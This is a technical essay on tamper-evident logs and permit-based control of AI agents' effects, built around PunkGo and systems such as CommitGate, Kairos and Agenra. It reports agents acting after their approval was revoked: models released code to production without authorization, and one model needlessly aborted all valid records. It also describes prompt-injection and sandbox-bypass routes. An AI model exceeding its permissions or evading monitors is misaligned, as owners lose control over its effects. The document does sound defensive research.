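PunkGo's documentation for version 0.4.0 acknowledges that an administrator could rebuild the tree. It calls this limit acceptable for people who trust their own hardware, but not for audits by outsiders who don't trust the operator. That description is fair, but the limit weakens the case for using PunkGo to settle disputes. The machine's owner is often a party to the dispute, and the other side has no reason to trust a record that the owner could have rewritten.

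Crosby and Wallach instead treat whoever keeps the log as untrusted. They argue that preventing the keeper from destroying or changing the data is impractical, so the aim should be to detect tampering, which is possible only if someone examines the log. Someone outside must save earlier root hashes and demand proofs that later ones are consistent with them.

Zhang also says that PunkGo's design can expose a log with two versions, because if two people get different root hashes from the kernel, at least one hash doesn't belong to the true log. This holds only if both hashes cover the same number of entries, since an honest log's root hash changes with every new entry. If the numbers differ, a consistency proof can show whether both hashes come from the same log. Zhang acknowledges that the protection works only if two independent people compare their hashes, which doesn't happen on a single-user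 computer unless the root hashes also go somewhere outside it.

### Signed checkpoints

A checkpoint contains the log's name, the number of entries and the root hash. Zhang's preprint already describes PunkGo's checkpoints as signed, but the kernel has signed them with a secret key only since version 0.5.0.

A signature exposes tampering by someone who can edit the database but can't use the signing key. That person can rebuild the tree but can't produce a valid checkpoint for the new root hash. If the key is on the same machine, though, an administrator can usually read it or replace the kernel with a program that signs anything.

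A signature doesn't show whether someone has deleted entries from the end of the log. If the kernel signed a checkpoint when the log had six entries, that checkpoint is still valid after someone deletes entries 7 and 8. A reader needs a later checkpoint to detect the deletion, and the administrator can delete all the later ones stored on the machine.

If two readers hold signed checkpoints that both cover eight entries but have different root hashes, they can prove that someone used the key to sign two versions of the log. They will only find out if they compare checkpoints. Crosby and Wallach say that every checkpoint must have some chance of being audited, and that random checks make regular tampering very risky. If auditors check each checkpoint with a probability of 10%, someone who issues 50 false ones has a $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, chance of escaping detection. Someone who issues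 only one has a 90% chance, and many disputes depend on a single entry.

Individual receipts could help in a similar way. In the system that Laurie and colleagues specify, a certificate log signs a promise to include a certificate, and that promise is evidence against the log if the certificate is later missing. Zhang does not mention a signature on the receipts that PunkGo's kernel issues. Without one, an actor whose entry has disappeared would find it hard to prove that the receipt came from the kernel.

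### Trusted timestamps

PunkGo's companion program punkgo-jack can send a checkpoint's hash to a time-stamping authority, an outside service that adds the current time and signs the result. The timestamp shows that the checkpoint existed by that time. PunkGo's documentation for version 0.5.1 describes this as protection against backdating.

Suppose the log gets a timestamp on Monday and the administrator rewrites entry 3 on Friday. The authority won't issue a Monday timestamp for Friday's root hash. Anyone who has Monday's checkpoint and its timestamp can ask for a consistency proof, which the administrator can't produce.

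However, the administrator might hide Monday's timestamp and show only a new one from Friday. A promise to get a timestamp every day would at least make the gap suspicious. The administrator could also have prepared two logs on Monday and had both timestamped, since the authority doesn't compare a checkpoint with earlier ones.

*The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), a draft from August 2026, describes a log much like PunkGo's, in which the entries stay private on the owner's machine and only small checkpoints leave it. It notes that a service that only adds timestamps can confirm that a checkpoint existed at a certain time, but not that it continues an earlier one.

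### Outside witnesses

A witness is an outside service that remembers a log's latest checkpoint and countersigns a new one only if it continues the old one. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* sets out the steps. The log's operator sends the new checkpoint, the size of the last one the witness signed, and a consistency proof between them. The witness then makes these checks:

1. The checkpoint has a valid signature from a key that the witness trusts for this log.
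2. The old size matches the last checkpoint that the witness signed, and the new size isn't smaller.
3. The consistency proof is correct. If the size hasn't changed, the root hash must be the same as before.

If the checks pass, the witness saves the new checkpoint and returns a timestamped signature. It has to compare and save in a single step, because otherwise two simultaneous requests could leave it with the older checkpoint and no record of the latest entries.

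Such a service needs little storage or bandwidth. It stores one checkpoint per log and receives at most 63 hashes at a time, about 2 KB. It never receives the entries, so the owner doesn't have to reveal what the agent did.

A witness detects a rebuilt tree at the next checkpoint. If the witness has signed the root hash for six entries and the administrator then changes entry 3, no consistency proof can connect the old root hash with the new one. The witness also detects a log with fewer than six entries.

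One witness may not be enough to expose two versions of a log, because the administrator could show each version to a different witness. Readers can prevent this by requiring several signatures on each checkpoint, as *Transparency Log Cosignatures* recommends. If they accept a checkpoint only when three of five named witnesses have signed it, two conflicting checkpoints would need six signatures. At least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. Publishing each root hash in a newspaper, which Crosby and Wallach suggest for a time-stamping service, has a similar effect because everyone sees the same hash.

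A reader can still receive a genuine but outdated checkpoint. The timestamp in the witness's signature helps, but the witness protocol lists how to give auditors a current view as unfinished work.

Entries made since the last outside checkpoint have no such protection. Suppose a witness signs a checkpoint for six entries at 9:00, and the kernel adds entry 7 at 9:20 and entry 8 at 9:40. At 9:50 the administrator deletes entry 8 and rewrites entry 7. At 10:00 the witness receives a checkpoint for seven entries. It correctly continues the first six, so the witness signs it. According to Mih, the time available for such changes is the interval between checkpoints plus the witness's delay. Mih says nobody should present new entries as better protected than those in an ordinary log until a witness has signed for them.

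This gap matters because an agent or intruder who does damage can edit the log minutes later. Shorter intervals between checkpoints reduce the risk, and a harness could request a checkpoint immediately after any risky action. Mih also requires the owner to declare the longest interval in advance, so a late checkpoint is a warning sign. A witness that the owner runs doesn't count as independent.

Even good witnesses can't show that the owner has only one log, or that the kernel recorded every action. They do limit the harm from a stolen key, because the thief can sign false checkpoints but can't replace the checkpoints the witnesses have already saved.

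PunkGo has no witnesses so far. Its documentation for version 0.5.1 lists the tree, signatures and timestamps as its layers of protection. Its checkpoints already use a standard format for public logs, so adding witnesses shouldn't require a new design. But each owner would have to find services that will accept their key.

### A kernel in protected hardware

Zhang proposes running the kernel in a protected area of the processor and publishing its root hashes outside the machine. The processor would keep the administrator out of the kernel's memory. If the signing key never left the protected area, the administrator couldn't sign a forged checkpoint, and the processor's signed statement would let a reader detect a modified kernel.

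The database would probably remain on an ordinary disk, so an administrator could stop the kernel, restore yesterday's copy of the database and restart the kernel. The old copy's entries and signatures are genuine, so the kernel can't detect that today's entries are missing unless it can check the latest root hash against something the administrator can't reset. Two kernels started from the same copy could also produce two versions of the log. Protected hardware is therefore better at preventing forged entries than at preventing the removal of recent ones, and an administrator can still remove everything logged since the last outside checkpoint.

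Crosby and Wallach observe that hardware protection has to withstand an attacker who has physical possession of the machine. They prefer to make the log's keeper prove that the log is consistent, which requires fewer assumptions. The two methods work well together, since the hardware protects new entries from editing and witnesses detect when the log has been replaced with an old copy.

### Do the invariants form a chain?

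Zhang arranges PunkGo's five invariants in a chain: boundary enforcement, energy conservation, completeness, append-only and integrity. In the preprint, Zhang says that breaking any of them requires first breaking the one before it. If that were true, an attacker would have to get past the permission checks before tampering with the log.

Zhang's append-only test is a counterexample. All five submissions had passed the permission and energy checks and had entries. Zhang then changed one entry in the database without first breaking any of the other invariants.

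An untrusted agent can break the chain at another point without touching the database, by submitting an `execute` report with no exit code. Under Zhang's wording, completeness then fails, but the two invariants before it still hold. A fault that stopped the kernel from updating the root hash would break integrity even if every entry stayed in place.

The invariants all depend on correct kernel code and protected storage. Someone who controls the database can attack the log, the balances or the permissions in any order. The chain of invariants is more useful for explaining why each one matters. For example, a correct root hash has little value if the log beneath it is missing half its entries.

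### Deleting personal data

A log that reveals every change conflicts with laws that let people have their personal data erased. Suppose entry 3 has the target `customers/maria-lopez.pdf`, and Maria Lopez asks the company to delete everything it holds about her. Removing the entry and rebuilding the tree would look like tampering to anyone with an earlier checkpoint.

The company could delete the entry's contents but keep its leaf hash, $h_3$. All the other proofs would still work, because they need only the hash. In Mih's draft, the log usually contains only hashes from the start, and the owner can delete the underlying records separately. But a hash can reveal the original data if that data is easy to guess. Someone who suspects that a record contained only a particular phone number can hash that number and compare the result with the stored hash.

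Zhang instead proposes encrypting each person's entries with a separate key and storing hashes of the encrypted data in the tree. Destroying the key would make that person's entries unreadable and leave the tree unchanged. PunkGo doesn't do this yet. The company would have to destroy every copy of the key, including backups, and couldn't recall data that someone had already decrypted and exported. An entry about two people would need a rule for what happens when only one of them asks for erasure. Anything left unencrypted, such as the time or the target's name, would remain readable.

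Zhang also argues that the conflict often doesn't arise, because data protection law generally doesn't apply to someone who runs an agent on their own computer for personal purposes. That exemption doesn't cover companies, and even a private user's log can contain other people's names. Zhang adds that logging duties such as those in the EU AI Act may override a request for erasure. That argument would be harder to make after the required retention period of at least six months.

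The owner could also destroy keys to hide evidence, making an embarrassing entry unreadable and claiming that a customer had asked for the erasure. The tree would still show that an entry existed at that position, but not whether erasing it was justified.

Crosby and Wallach partly solve this problem for planned deletions. In their tree, the keeper of the log can mark important entries, and each node's hash includes whether anything below it is marked. The keeper can then delete unmarked entries and prove that no marked entry was among them. The marking rules must be set when the log begins, so the method suits routine clean-up better than unexpected requests. For a request like Maria Lopez's, the company could add an entry giving the legal reason for the erasure and who approved it, without repeating her name.

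## How can a committer-style kernel be made to control effects?

Witnesses and signed checkpoints can protect PunkGo's log, but `build_docs.sh` can still change `deploy.yaml`. To prevent that, the kernel would have to approve or reject each change before it happens, and the component that makes changes durable would have to refuse any that the kernel hasn't approved. The kernel could still leave all the work to other programs.

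### Asking for a permit first

A permit is an authorization for one exact effect, which the executor or the sink demands before acting. In the running example, the sink is the file store. Suppose only the file store can write to the workspace, and the build script works on a copy. When the script finishes, the harness compares the copy with the original and finds some new pages and a changed `deploy.yaml`. For each changed file, the design works like this:

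1. Request. The harness sends the kernel a planned `mutate` with the file's name and a fingerprint of its new contents.
2. Decision. The kernel checks the plan against the agent's permissions.
3. Record. The kernel enters the approved plan in its log.
4. Permit. The kernel signs a permit for this one change and returns it to the harness.
5. Effect. The harness gives the file store the permit and the new contents. The file store checks that they match and writes the file.
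6. Outcome. The file store reports the result to the kernel, which logs it.

The new pages go through all six steps. The request for `deploy.yaml` fails at step 2, so the harness gets no permit. If a faulty harness skips the request and sends the file straight to the file store, the store rejects the write.

The permit check has to be at the file store, because a permit to run `build_docs.sh` would let the script make both writes. A check at the executor is enough only when the request describes the whole effect, as with a tool that sends a single email.

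PunkGo already has some of the necessary parts. It accepts a planned `mutate` and has a signing key, which it uses for checkpoints. But its receipts can't serve as permits, because a receipt only identifies a log entry. As Zhang describes it, a receipt has no expiry date, and nothing marks it as used. PunkGo would also need a new kind of submission for planned program runs, since an `execute` must include an exit code, which exists only after the program has run.

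With that addition, PunkGo's holds could delay effects. In the earlier example, `external/publish.sh` uploaded a customer's name two hours before anyone rejected the request. If the executor needed a permit to start the script, the upload would wait for the person's answer.

The new order also improves the log. The kernel logs each plan before it issues the permit, and the file store writes nothing without a permit, so every change made through the file store has a log entry. For this sink, the log is complete over effects as well as submissions. It may still contain approved plans that were never carried out, which is why step 6 is useful. Leaving rejected submissions out of the log also does less harm than before, because a rejected plan no longer describes a change that has already happened.

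*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same order to network traffic. The system opens a new HTTPS connection for an agent only after an outside ledger has a record of it. It logs other operations as they happen.

### Four conditions on the permit

A permit controls an effect only if it meets four conditions.

A request for approval must specify the exact effect, including the target, the operation and a fingerprint of the new contents. Otherwise the harness could get approval for a spelling correction and then write something else.

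A permit must work only once. Otherwise an agent with a permit for a €200 payment could make that payment ten times. The sink must record the permit as used in the same indivisible step as the effect. If it makes the payment first and crashes before recording the use, the permit still works after the restart.

It must expire. An agent could otherwise collect permits today and use them next month, after its owner has revoked its permissions.

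Finally, the agent must have no other credential for the sink. If a coding agent has its own key to a repository, it can publish without a permit. Abdollahi and colleagues keep such credentials in a separate virtual machine that the agent can't read, and use them only for requests that the policy allows. An agent that finds another route to the network still can't log in to the user's accounts, but it could send data to a site that requires no login.

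*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) tested a design much like this. Faramesh puts an "Action Authorization Boundary" between an agent and its tools. It first converts each request to a standard form, so that requests that differ only in field order get the same fingerprint. If the policy allows the action, Faramesh signs an expiring permit that contains the fingerprint. The executor rejects any request without a matching permit. If the decision process fails or times out, the action doesn't go ahead.

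In Fatmi's tests, 10,000 direct calls to a tool all failed, as did 10,000 attempts to use an old permit for a new action. When 64 workers submitted a million copies of one request, the action never ran twice. The median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, and the 95th percentile was 9.61 milliseconds.

Fatmi's coverage figure is harder to reconcile with these results. Fatmi defines coverage as one minus the share of execution attempts in which an action ran without a valid permit. In normal operation it was 0.9993, or seven such executions in every 10,000 attempts. Fatmi attributes the shortfall to deliberately injected faults and malformed requests, but a boundary that nobody can bypass should block those too. Fatmi is the preprint's only author and ran the tests on one computer with a test executor.

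Standard forms can also weaken the first condition. In Fatmi's example, an email with the text "ok" and one with "ok" followed by a space have the same fingerprint. The extra space is harmless in an email, but it can change the meaning of a shell command or a configuration file. The executor should therefore carry out the standard form that the policy approved and discard the original request.

### When the pair is a reference monitor

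The kernel and the file store can together meet Anderson's definition of a reference monitor, although neither does alone. The system always invokes the check if every write needs a permit and no other program can write to the workspace. The pair is tamper-proof if the agent can't change either program, the signing key or the list of used permits. Both programs must be small enough to test completely, which is realistic for a file store that only compares a permit with a request, but much less so for a full database server.

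In Basin and colleagues' terms, the write to `deploy.yaml` becomes a controllable event. The kernel decides whether to allow the write, and the file store enforces that decision. The kernel still starts no process and writes no file outside its own log.

The trusted computing base grows to include the file store and whatever keeps the build script away from the original files. The guarantee covers only what is behind the file store, so if the agent can also send email, the mail service needs its own permit check.

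### Why an earlier approval isn't enough

Moving the decision before the effect leaves time for conditions to change. Suppose a person approves a new version of a documentation page at 9:00 and the harness writes it at 9:20. In between, the person may withdraw the approval, or a colleague may make edits to the page that the write would erase. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure, in which a program checks a condition and later acts on it when it is no longer true.

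Agent products have had such failures. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about faults, since fixed, in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five of them, an approval survived a change that should have ended it. For example, after a user approved the command `sh ./script.sh`, OpenClaw would still run it even if someone had since rewritten the script.

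In the other 12, nothing changed in the meantime, but the approval didn't cover what the product did. In one case, OpenClaw displayed a command for approval and ran it with arguments it hadn't shown. In another, a user approved a plugin at a fixed version, but Claude Code installed the latest version from a branch with the same name. An exact permit would prevent mismatches like these, provided the person also sees the exact effect. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

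Web services have a standard way to check that a target hasn't changed: a client can send a request that takes effect only if the document is still at a given version. This check detects a change to the target but not a withdrawn approval. Suppose an agent prepares a software release and the owner then revokes permission to publish it. The release itself hasn't changed, so the version check passes and the service publishes something that nobody currently approves.

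PunkGo repeats its permission checks after a person approves a held action, but it doesn't check the file's version, so it wouldn't detect an edit a colleague made during the wait.

### CommitGate's five kinds of evidence

Santos-Grueiro proposes that a sink should apply an effect only if at least one complete justification for it holds at the moment when the effect becomes durable. CommitGate is a monitor that puts this rule into practice. A justification contains up to five kinds of evidence, which may come from different services. Santos-Grueiro's main example is an agent that wants to change the status of ticket 42 in a support system:

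| Evidence | What it establishes | For ticket 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Someone with the authority permits this exact effect and has not withdrawn the permission | Approval 3 permits the new status |
| Premises | The facts behind the permission are still true | The ticket is still at version 7 |
| Dependencies | Everything that had to finish first has finished | The approval is final |
| Binding | The request matches the permitted effect | Same ticket, operation and content |
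| Eligibility | The agent may still act through this branch of its work | No condition in this case |

Every policy must require a grant and a binding, and may require the other three. Let $c$ be the exact effect that the sink is about to apply, and let $J$ be a justification with grant $g_J$, premises $P_J$, dependencies $O_J$, binding $b_J$ and eligibility $e_J$. The sink accepts $J$ if

$$\begin{aligned}\text{Valid}(J) \equiv\ & \text{Shape}(J) \wedge \text{Trusted}(J) \wedge \text{Coherent}(J)\\ & \wedge\ \text{Live}(g_J,c) \wedge \text{Current}(P_J) \wedge \text{Ready}(O_J)\\ & \wedge\ \text{Bound}(b_J,c) \wedge \text{Eligible}(e_J)\end{aligned}$$

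The second and third lines are the five tests in the table. On the first line, "Shape" means that every required piece of evidence appears exactly once, and "Trusted" means that each piece comes from a service authorized to supply it. "Coherent" means that all the pieces name the same justification.

The ticket example shows why coherence is necessary. Someone gives approval 3 while the ticket is at version 7, and the ticket then changes to version 8. Someone gives approval 4 for the new version and later revokes it, but nobody revokes approval 3. The agent now asks to change the ticket's status.

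| Justification | Grant | Premise | Separate checks | CommitGate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Live | Version 7, out of date | Refuse | Refuse |
| Approval 4 | Revoked | Version 8, current | Refuse | Refuse |
| Mixture | Live, from approval 3 | Version 8, from approval 4 | Accept | Refuse |

Every piece of evidence in the mixture is genuine and current, but nobody who currently approves the change has approved it for version 8. Suppose the agent wants to close the ticket, and version 8 added a customer's message that the fault had come back. The person who gave approval 3 never saw that message, and the person who gave approval 4 saw it and then withdrew the approval.

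CommitGate requires one justification that passes every test, or $\exists J\,\forall s$, where $s$ stands for a kind of evidence. Separate checks impose a weaker condition, $\forall s\,\exists J$, which requires only that each test is passed by some justification, not necessarily the same one. However, none of the 17 advisories involved a mixture, and Santos-Grueiro observed mixtures only in constructed cases.

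The rule also avoids some needless refusals. If approval 4 were still live, its own complete justification would be enough, even though approval 3 is out of date.

### Making the check and the effect one step

CommitGate checks the evidence before it calls the sink, but something can still change between the check and the write. The sink therefore has to check again in the same indivisible step as the effect. A database can do both in one transaction, during which nobody else can change the relevant records.

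This works only when one service holds all the records. If an approval service keeps the approvals and a ticket service keeps the tickets, the ticket service can't lock the approvals. Instead, the approval service issues a reservation, a single-use permit that expires and allows only the exact effect on a given version of the ticket. The ticket service marks the reservation as used and changes the ticket in the same transaction.

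A permit from PunkGo's kernel would serve the same purpose, because the kernel stores the envelopes while the files are in the file store. To prevent a write from overwriting a colleague's edit, the permit would also have to specify which version of the file the write replaces.

Revoking an approval doesn't cancel a reservation that the approval service has already issued. In one test, the service issued a reservation at tick 10 of a simulated clock, with expiry at tick 12. The owner revoked the approval at tick 11. The sink would still have accepted the reservation at tick 12, but refused it at tick 13. If a reservation lasts for a time $\tau$ and each service's clock is within $\epsilon$ of the correct time, the sink can use it at most $\tau + 2\epsilon$ after issue. With a lifetime of ten seconds and clocks accurate to a millisecond, that is 10.002 seconds.

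Santos-Grueiro used the proof checker Lean to prove this limit and the main safety result, that every effect has a valid justification when the sink applies it. The proofs cover a model of the system rather than its Python code, and they assume that every protected effect goes through the sink and that the check and the effect are one step. To show that the approval was given for the current version, they also assume that the services issue honest evidence. The two prototypes that use reservations don't fully meet this assumption.

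### What agents did when they lost permission

A careful agent might notice that its permission no longer holds. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 tasks that involved changing local services. Each model had instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through a task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact that it depended on. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status.

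The table shows how often each model completed its task through an unauthorized effect when there was no permit check. Each figure is out of 36 runs unless the table gives another total.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

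Fable's totals are smaller because they exclude runs in which its provider refused a request. When the agent received no signal, some of these failures were unavoidable because it had no way to find out that an approval was no longer in effect. But its ordinary tools would have revealed 14 of the 36 changes, and GPT still completed 8 of those tasks without authorization.

Notices worked well for the three strongest models. The status tool helped mainly GPT, which used it after the change in 34 of its 36 runs. Most of Qwen's failures after a notice happened because it sent the preparation and the final write together, so the write went out before the notice could arrive. A better model wouldn't remove the problem entirely, since an owner can always withdraw an approval just after the agent last checks it.

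Relying on the model's caution can also block valid actions. In another experiment, Santos-Grueiro gave the models a record, told them whether it was still valid, and asked them to commit or abort. Qwen committed 207 of 215 invalid records. GPT committed only 4, but it also aborted all 54 valid ones. Its stated reason was that the records needed to be checked again, which the experiment didn't allow.

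A coding experiment tested the sink's protection in a longer task. Agents fixed old bugs in the Requests software library, tested their fixes and published them. In one condition, the owner revoked permission to publish to production after the agent had read the approval. Across GPT, Fable and Sonnet, 12 runs in this condition had no permission check at the repository. In all 12, the agent released code to production without authorization, and the code passed its tests every time.

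With CommitGate and a repository that checked the permission in the same step as the update, none of the 12 runs in which the owner revoked permission changed production. In 11 of them, the agent instead published to a staging site, which it had separate approval to use and which its instructions named as the fallback. In the other, it stopped. The repository accepted all 12 releases when the owner had revoked nothing. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, so their results provide little evidence.

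The difference between 12 and 0 follows from the design, because only one repository checked the permission. The useful findings are that the agents did not notice the revocation themselves and that most of them found a permitted way to continue after the refusal.

A test of ordinary approval software gave a similar result. LangChain, a framework for building agents, can pause a tool call until a person approves it, but doesn't check again before running the tool. In 23 runs where something changed during the pause, LangChain made 28 unauthorized writes. With CommitGate's checks added, it made none of them.

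Santos-Grueiro also found that CommitGate added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the first check and, on average, less than a millisecond to a complete operation of 47 to 57 milliseconds. These figures compare CommitGate with a simpler program that made the same checks and used the same reservations. An unprotected write would skip the first check and the reservation, so protection adds more than a millisecond in total.

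### Holding effects at the sandbox boundary

*Kairos* reaches the same goal without permits. It runs the agent in a small virtual machine and holds the agent's effects at the machine's edge until a monitor releases them. The monitor is an edit automaton of the kind Ligatti and colleagues described, and it needs no cooperation from the agent or the sink.

In the running example, the build script's changes would stay in the agent's private copy until the monitor released or refused them. *Kairos* would merge released changes into the workspace. It would discard refused changes and tell the agent, so that the agent didn't continue as if they had been made.

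A policy file states which sources the owner trusts and who may receive sensitive data. The monitor releases an effect if the values that determine what it does, such as the recipient of an email, come from a trusted source. A language model decides unclear cases, but it can't release anything the policy forbids. The monitor treats a failed or unreadable answer from the model as a refusal.

In the AgentDojo tests, this arrangement cut successful attacks to 2.7% without harming ordinary work. Refusing every unclear effect, by contrast, roughly halved the number of tasks agents completed. The policy alone released 83% of the effects in the ordinary runs, so only a minority went to the language model for a decision.

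For these tests, the developers connected *Kairos* to AgentDojo through an adapter instead of using the virtual machine, because AgentDojo's tools are simulations inside one program. The adapter gave the monitor the name and arguments of each tool call, whereas the real boundary shows only file operations and network requests. The developers timed the real boundary separately and found that it added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each network request.

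*Kairos* performed worse on harder tests. Attackers who could rewrite their instructions over six rounds succeeded in 8.8% of cases. The successful attacks exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks, *Kairos* cut successful attacks from 37.8% to 1.7%. However, agents under attack completed 37.1% of their tasks with *Kairos*, compared with 55.5% without a defence. The developers attribute this loss to later steps that depended on held effects.

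The guarantee that nothing leaves before the monitor releases it rests on three assumptions:

- The agent has no channel to the outside except the ones that *Kairos* watches.
- The company that runs the model doesn't collude with the attacker, since *Kairos* releases all traffic to that company automatically.
- The host computer and the monitor work correctly, and the attacker can't reach them.

A committer-style kernel could work with such a boundary. *Kairos* allows a person or another policy program to decide the unclear cases, and PunkGo's kernel could take that role. The monitor would send the kernel a description of each held effect, and the kernel would check it, log it and return a decision. Because the descriptions would come from the monitor instead of the agent, a dishonest or faulty harness could no longer leave out the change to `deploy.yaml`.

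Each approach suits different effects. *Kairos* can protect local files without changing the programs that write them. For a remote service, it loses control once it releases a request, and an approval could lapse before the service acts. A service can avoid acting on a lapsed approval by checking a permit in the same step as the effect, but somebody has to build that check into the service.

### Spending a permit before the tool runs

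*Agenra* also uses permits for exact calls, but its monitor consumes them itself before the tool runs. In the developers' example, an agent may email the public parts of a report to Alice once. A reviewer approves the exact call. The monitor checks that the agent's call matches the approved one, deducts one from the number of emails allowed, marks the permit as used and only then lets the program call the mail tool.

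If the tool fails, the agent gets neither the permit nor the quota back. This prevents the agent from sending the same mail twice when the first one went out but the confirmation was lost. However, a harmless network error can use up the only permitted attempt, and the agent then needs new permission to try again.

In *Agenra*, an approval refers to a particular stored value. If the agent produces the summary again, the old approval doesn't cover it, even if every word is identical. This is a stricter test of whether two calls are the same than comparing their fingerprints.

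The developers proved in Lean that each permit leads to at most one call of the tool, and that the call matches what the reviewer approved. The proof assumes that the monitor handles one call at a time and that nothing bypasses it. It doesn't cover what the tool does once called. If the facts behind the approval change after the monitor has used the permit, the mail tool still sends the message. CommitGate's check at the sink catches such a change, provided that the sink can detect it.

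### What control costs

Unlike recording, a permit system can stop an agent from working, sometimes without good reason. In Santos-Grueiro's ticket tests, an approval covered one version of the whole ticket, so when someone changed a field the agent had never read, the sink refused the agent's write. In another case, the models grouped two approved writes to the same ticket. The first write created a new version, so the second no longer had a valid approval.

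More precise conditions reduce these refusals. One set of tests included nine harmless changes elsewhere in the system. The sink refused all nine writes when it relied on a single version counter for the whole service, and accepted all nine when the evidence covered only the facts relevant to each effect. Somebody has to identify those facts, and if they miss one, the sink will accept effects that it should refuse.

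Keeping such a policy up to date is also difficult, because broadening one permission can block a sequence of actions that was allowed before. *Agenra* gives a small example. An agent may delete file B once under its first permission and file A once under its second. An administrator then extends the first permission to cover either file. The monitor uses the first permission that fits, so deleting A now uses up the permission that the agent needs to delete B. The agent can no longer delete A and then B, though it can now delete A twice.

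*Agenra* includes a tool that checks whether a revised policy still allows every sequence of calls that the old one allowed. The developers tried it on 51 revisions they had written themselves. It approved all 21 that kept the old sequences and none of the 30 that broke one. The tool doesn't check whether a revision is safe. For example, it approves doubling the number of emails in the report example, although the agent can then send the report twice with a second approval.

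Connecting sinks also takes work. The code that connects LangChain to CommitGate is 187 lines long, and the connections for three other test services took 90 to 101 lines each on top of a shared base. Santos-Grueiro controlled those services and could make the check and the effect a single step. An ordinary disk doesn't check permits, and an outside mail provider is unlikely to accept them from someone's home computer. The owner can put a gateway in front of such sinks and give it the only credentials, but the gateway can't make its check part of the provider's transaction.

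Permits can also cause delays and lost work when many agents act at once. In one test, 16 workers tried to change the same ticket with reservations for the same version. Each time, one succeeded and the other 15 had to start again with new approvals. When the workers changed different tickets from a single client program, almost none finished within a 100-millisecond limit, because the median delay before using a reservation was 342 milliseconds. With a separate program for each worker, more than 95% finished in time. Longer limits prevent these timeouts, but they also leave more time in which a revoked approval can still take effect.

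Availability would be a particular problem for PunkGo. Currently, if the kernel stops, the agent keeps working and punkgo-jack stores the events for later. If the agent needed permits, it couldn't change anything until the kernel was running again, and any owner who let it continue without permits would lose the protection they provide.

The kernel's speed would also start to matter. If the build changes forty pages, the harness needs forty permits, because each PunkGo action has one target. Getting them would take about 50 milliseconds at the speed Zhang measured for a short log, but around eight seconds at the speed extrapolated for a log of 100,000 entries.

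The energy budget would also limit real changes. In version 0.5.0, a small `mutate` uses 16 units, so an envelope of 100 units would allow six page updates and leave the other 34 pages out of date. To avoid a half-updated site, the kernel would have to approve the whole set of changes together, and the file store would have to apply either all of them or none.

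## Who must confine the agent's processes?

A permit check at the file store protects `deploy.yaml` only if the build script has no other way to write to the file. Something has to keep the script in its copy of the workspace, away from the original files and the log. Confinement means that the agent's processes can reach the outside only through monitored channels.

PunkGo's kernel doesn't confine the agent's processes. Zhang makes the actor responsible for sandboxing, which limits what a program can reach, and for working-directory isolation, which keeps a program's work in its own folder.

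This rule conflicts with PunkGo's threat model, which treats the agent as untrusted. The agent is also the actor, so the rule, taken literally, requires the untrusted party to confine itself. An agent that had picked up a malicious instruction could run `build_docs.sh` without a sandbox and then submit an ordinary `execute` report. The kernel would accept the report because it doesn't require evidence that the program ran in a sandbox.

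### Dividing the actor

Dividing the actor into its model, harness and executor removes the conflict. The model shouldn't decide what to confine because it is too easily misled, and the harness's job is to pass on the model's requests. The executor starts the process, so it can restrict it before the script's first instruction runs.

The executor must therefore confine the agent's processes, provided the operator (the person or company running the agent) installs and configures the executor and the agent can't change it. The processes that the executor starts are as untrusted as the model.

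Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, describes two products that divide the work of confining the agent's processes differently. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether the sandbox applies. A persuasive injected prompt, or a tired user who clicks "approve", can get that process to run a command without the sandbox.

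Claude Cowork, a product for general office work, originally ran the harness and the agent's code together in a virtual machine, and nothing outside the machine could grant an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the product stopped working. Anthropic then moved the harness out and left code execution inside. It considers the effect on security minimal, since the virtual machine still limits which files and network addresses the agent's code can reach. Local tool servers also moved out, so the virtual machine doesn't confine them, and administrators now have to decide which ones to allow.

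An untrusted program can help confine itself, as long as it can only add restrictions. Linux's Landlock feature lets an ordinary program permanently give up access to files, for itself and for every process it starts later. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) applies the same principle to agents. A privileged process loads the operator's rules before the agent starts. The agent can add rules while it works, but it can't remove or weaken the operator's. If an attacker controls the agent from the beginning, the agent may add no rules, but the operator's rules still apply.

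### Why not let the kernel run the programs?

PunkGo could avoid the problem by starting programs itself in a sandbox, but its kernel would then need code to set up sandboxes, capture output and clean up after crashes. All of that code would become part of the log's trusted computing base, where a bug could damage the record.

Portability is another reason to keep the sandbox out of the kernel, since a kernel with one built in would need a version for each operating system. Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, while Cowork's virtual machine relies on Apple's software on a Mac and Microsoft's on Windows. Zhang notes that eBPF, the feature behind *Agent-Warden*'s operating-system trace, works only on Linux. eBPF programs also can't wait for a person's approval, because they must finish within a limited number of steps.

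The kernel can also run with fewer rights. Loading a monitor into the operating system usually takes administrator rights, which a program that only keeps a log doesn't need.

Under this arrangement, anyone who relies on the `workspace/docs` restriction has to trust the executor and the sandbox as well as the kernel. Keeping execution out of the kernel can limit the damage from a fault, though it doesn't reduce the total amount of trusted code. For example, a script that escapes through a flaw in the sandbox still can't rewrite a log that belongs to a different user account.

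This benefit disappears if the executor runs with full administrator rights, because an attacker who takes it over can also change the log. The executor should have only the rights it needs to start and restrict processes.

Zhang lists example sandboxes for actors as future work, naming Docker, which runs containers, and Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines. Without these examples, everyone who connects an agent to PunkGo must choose and configure a sandbox themselves.

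### What the executor has to ensure

For the documentation agent, the executor's duties come down to five requirements:

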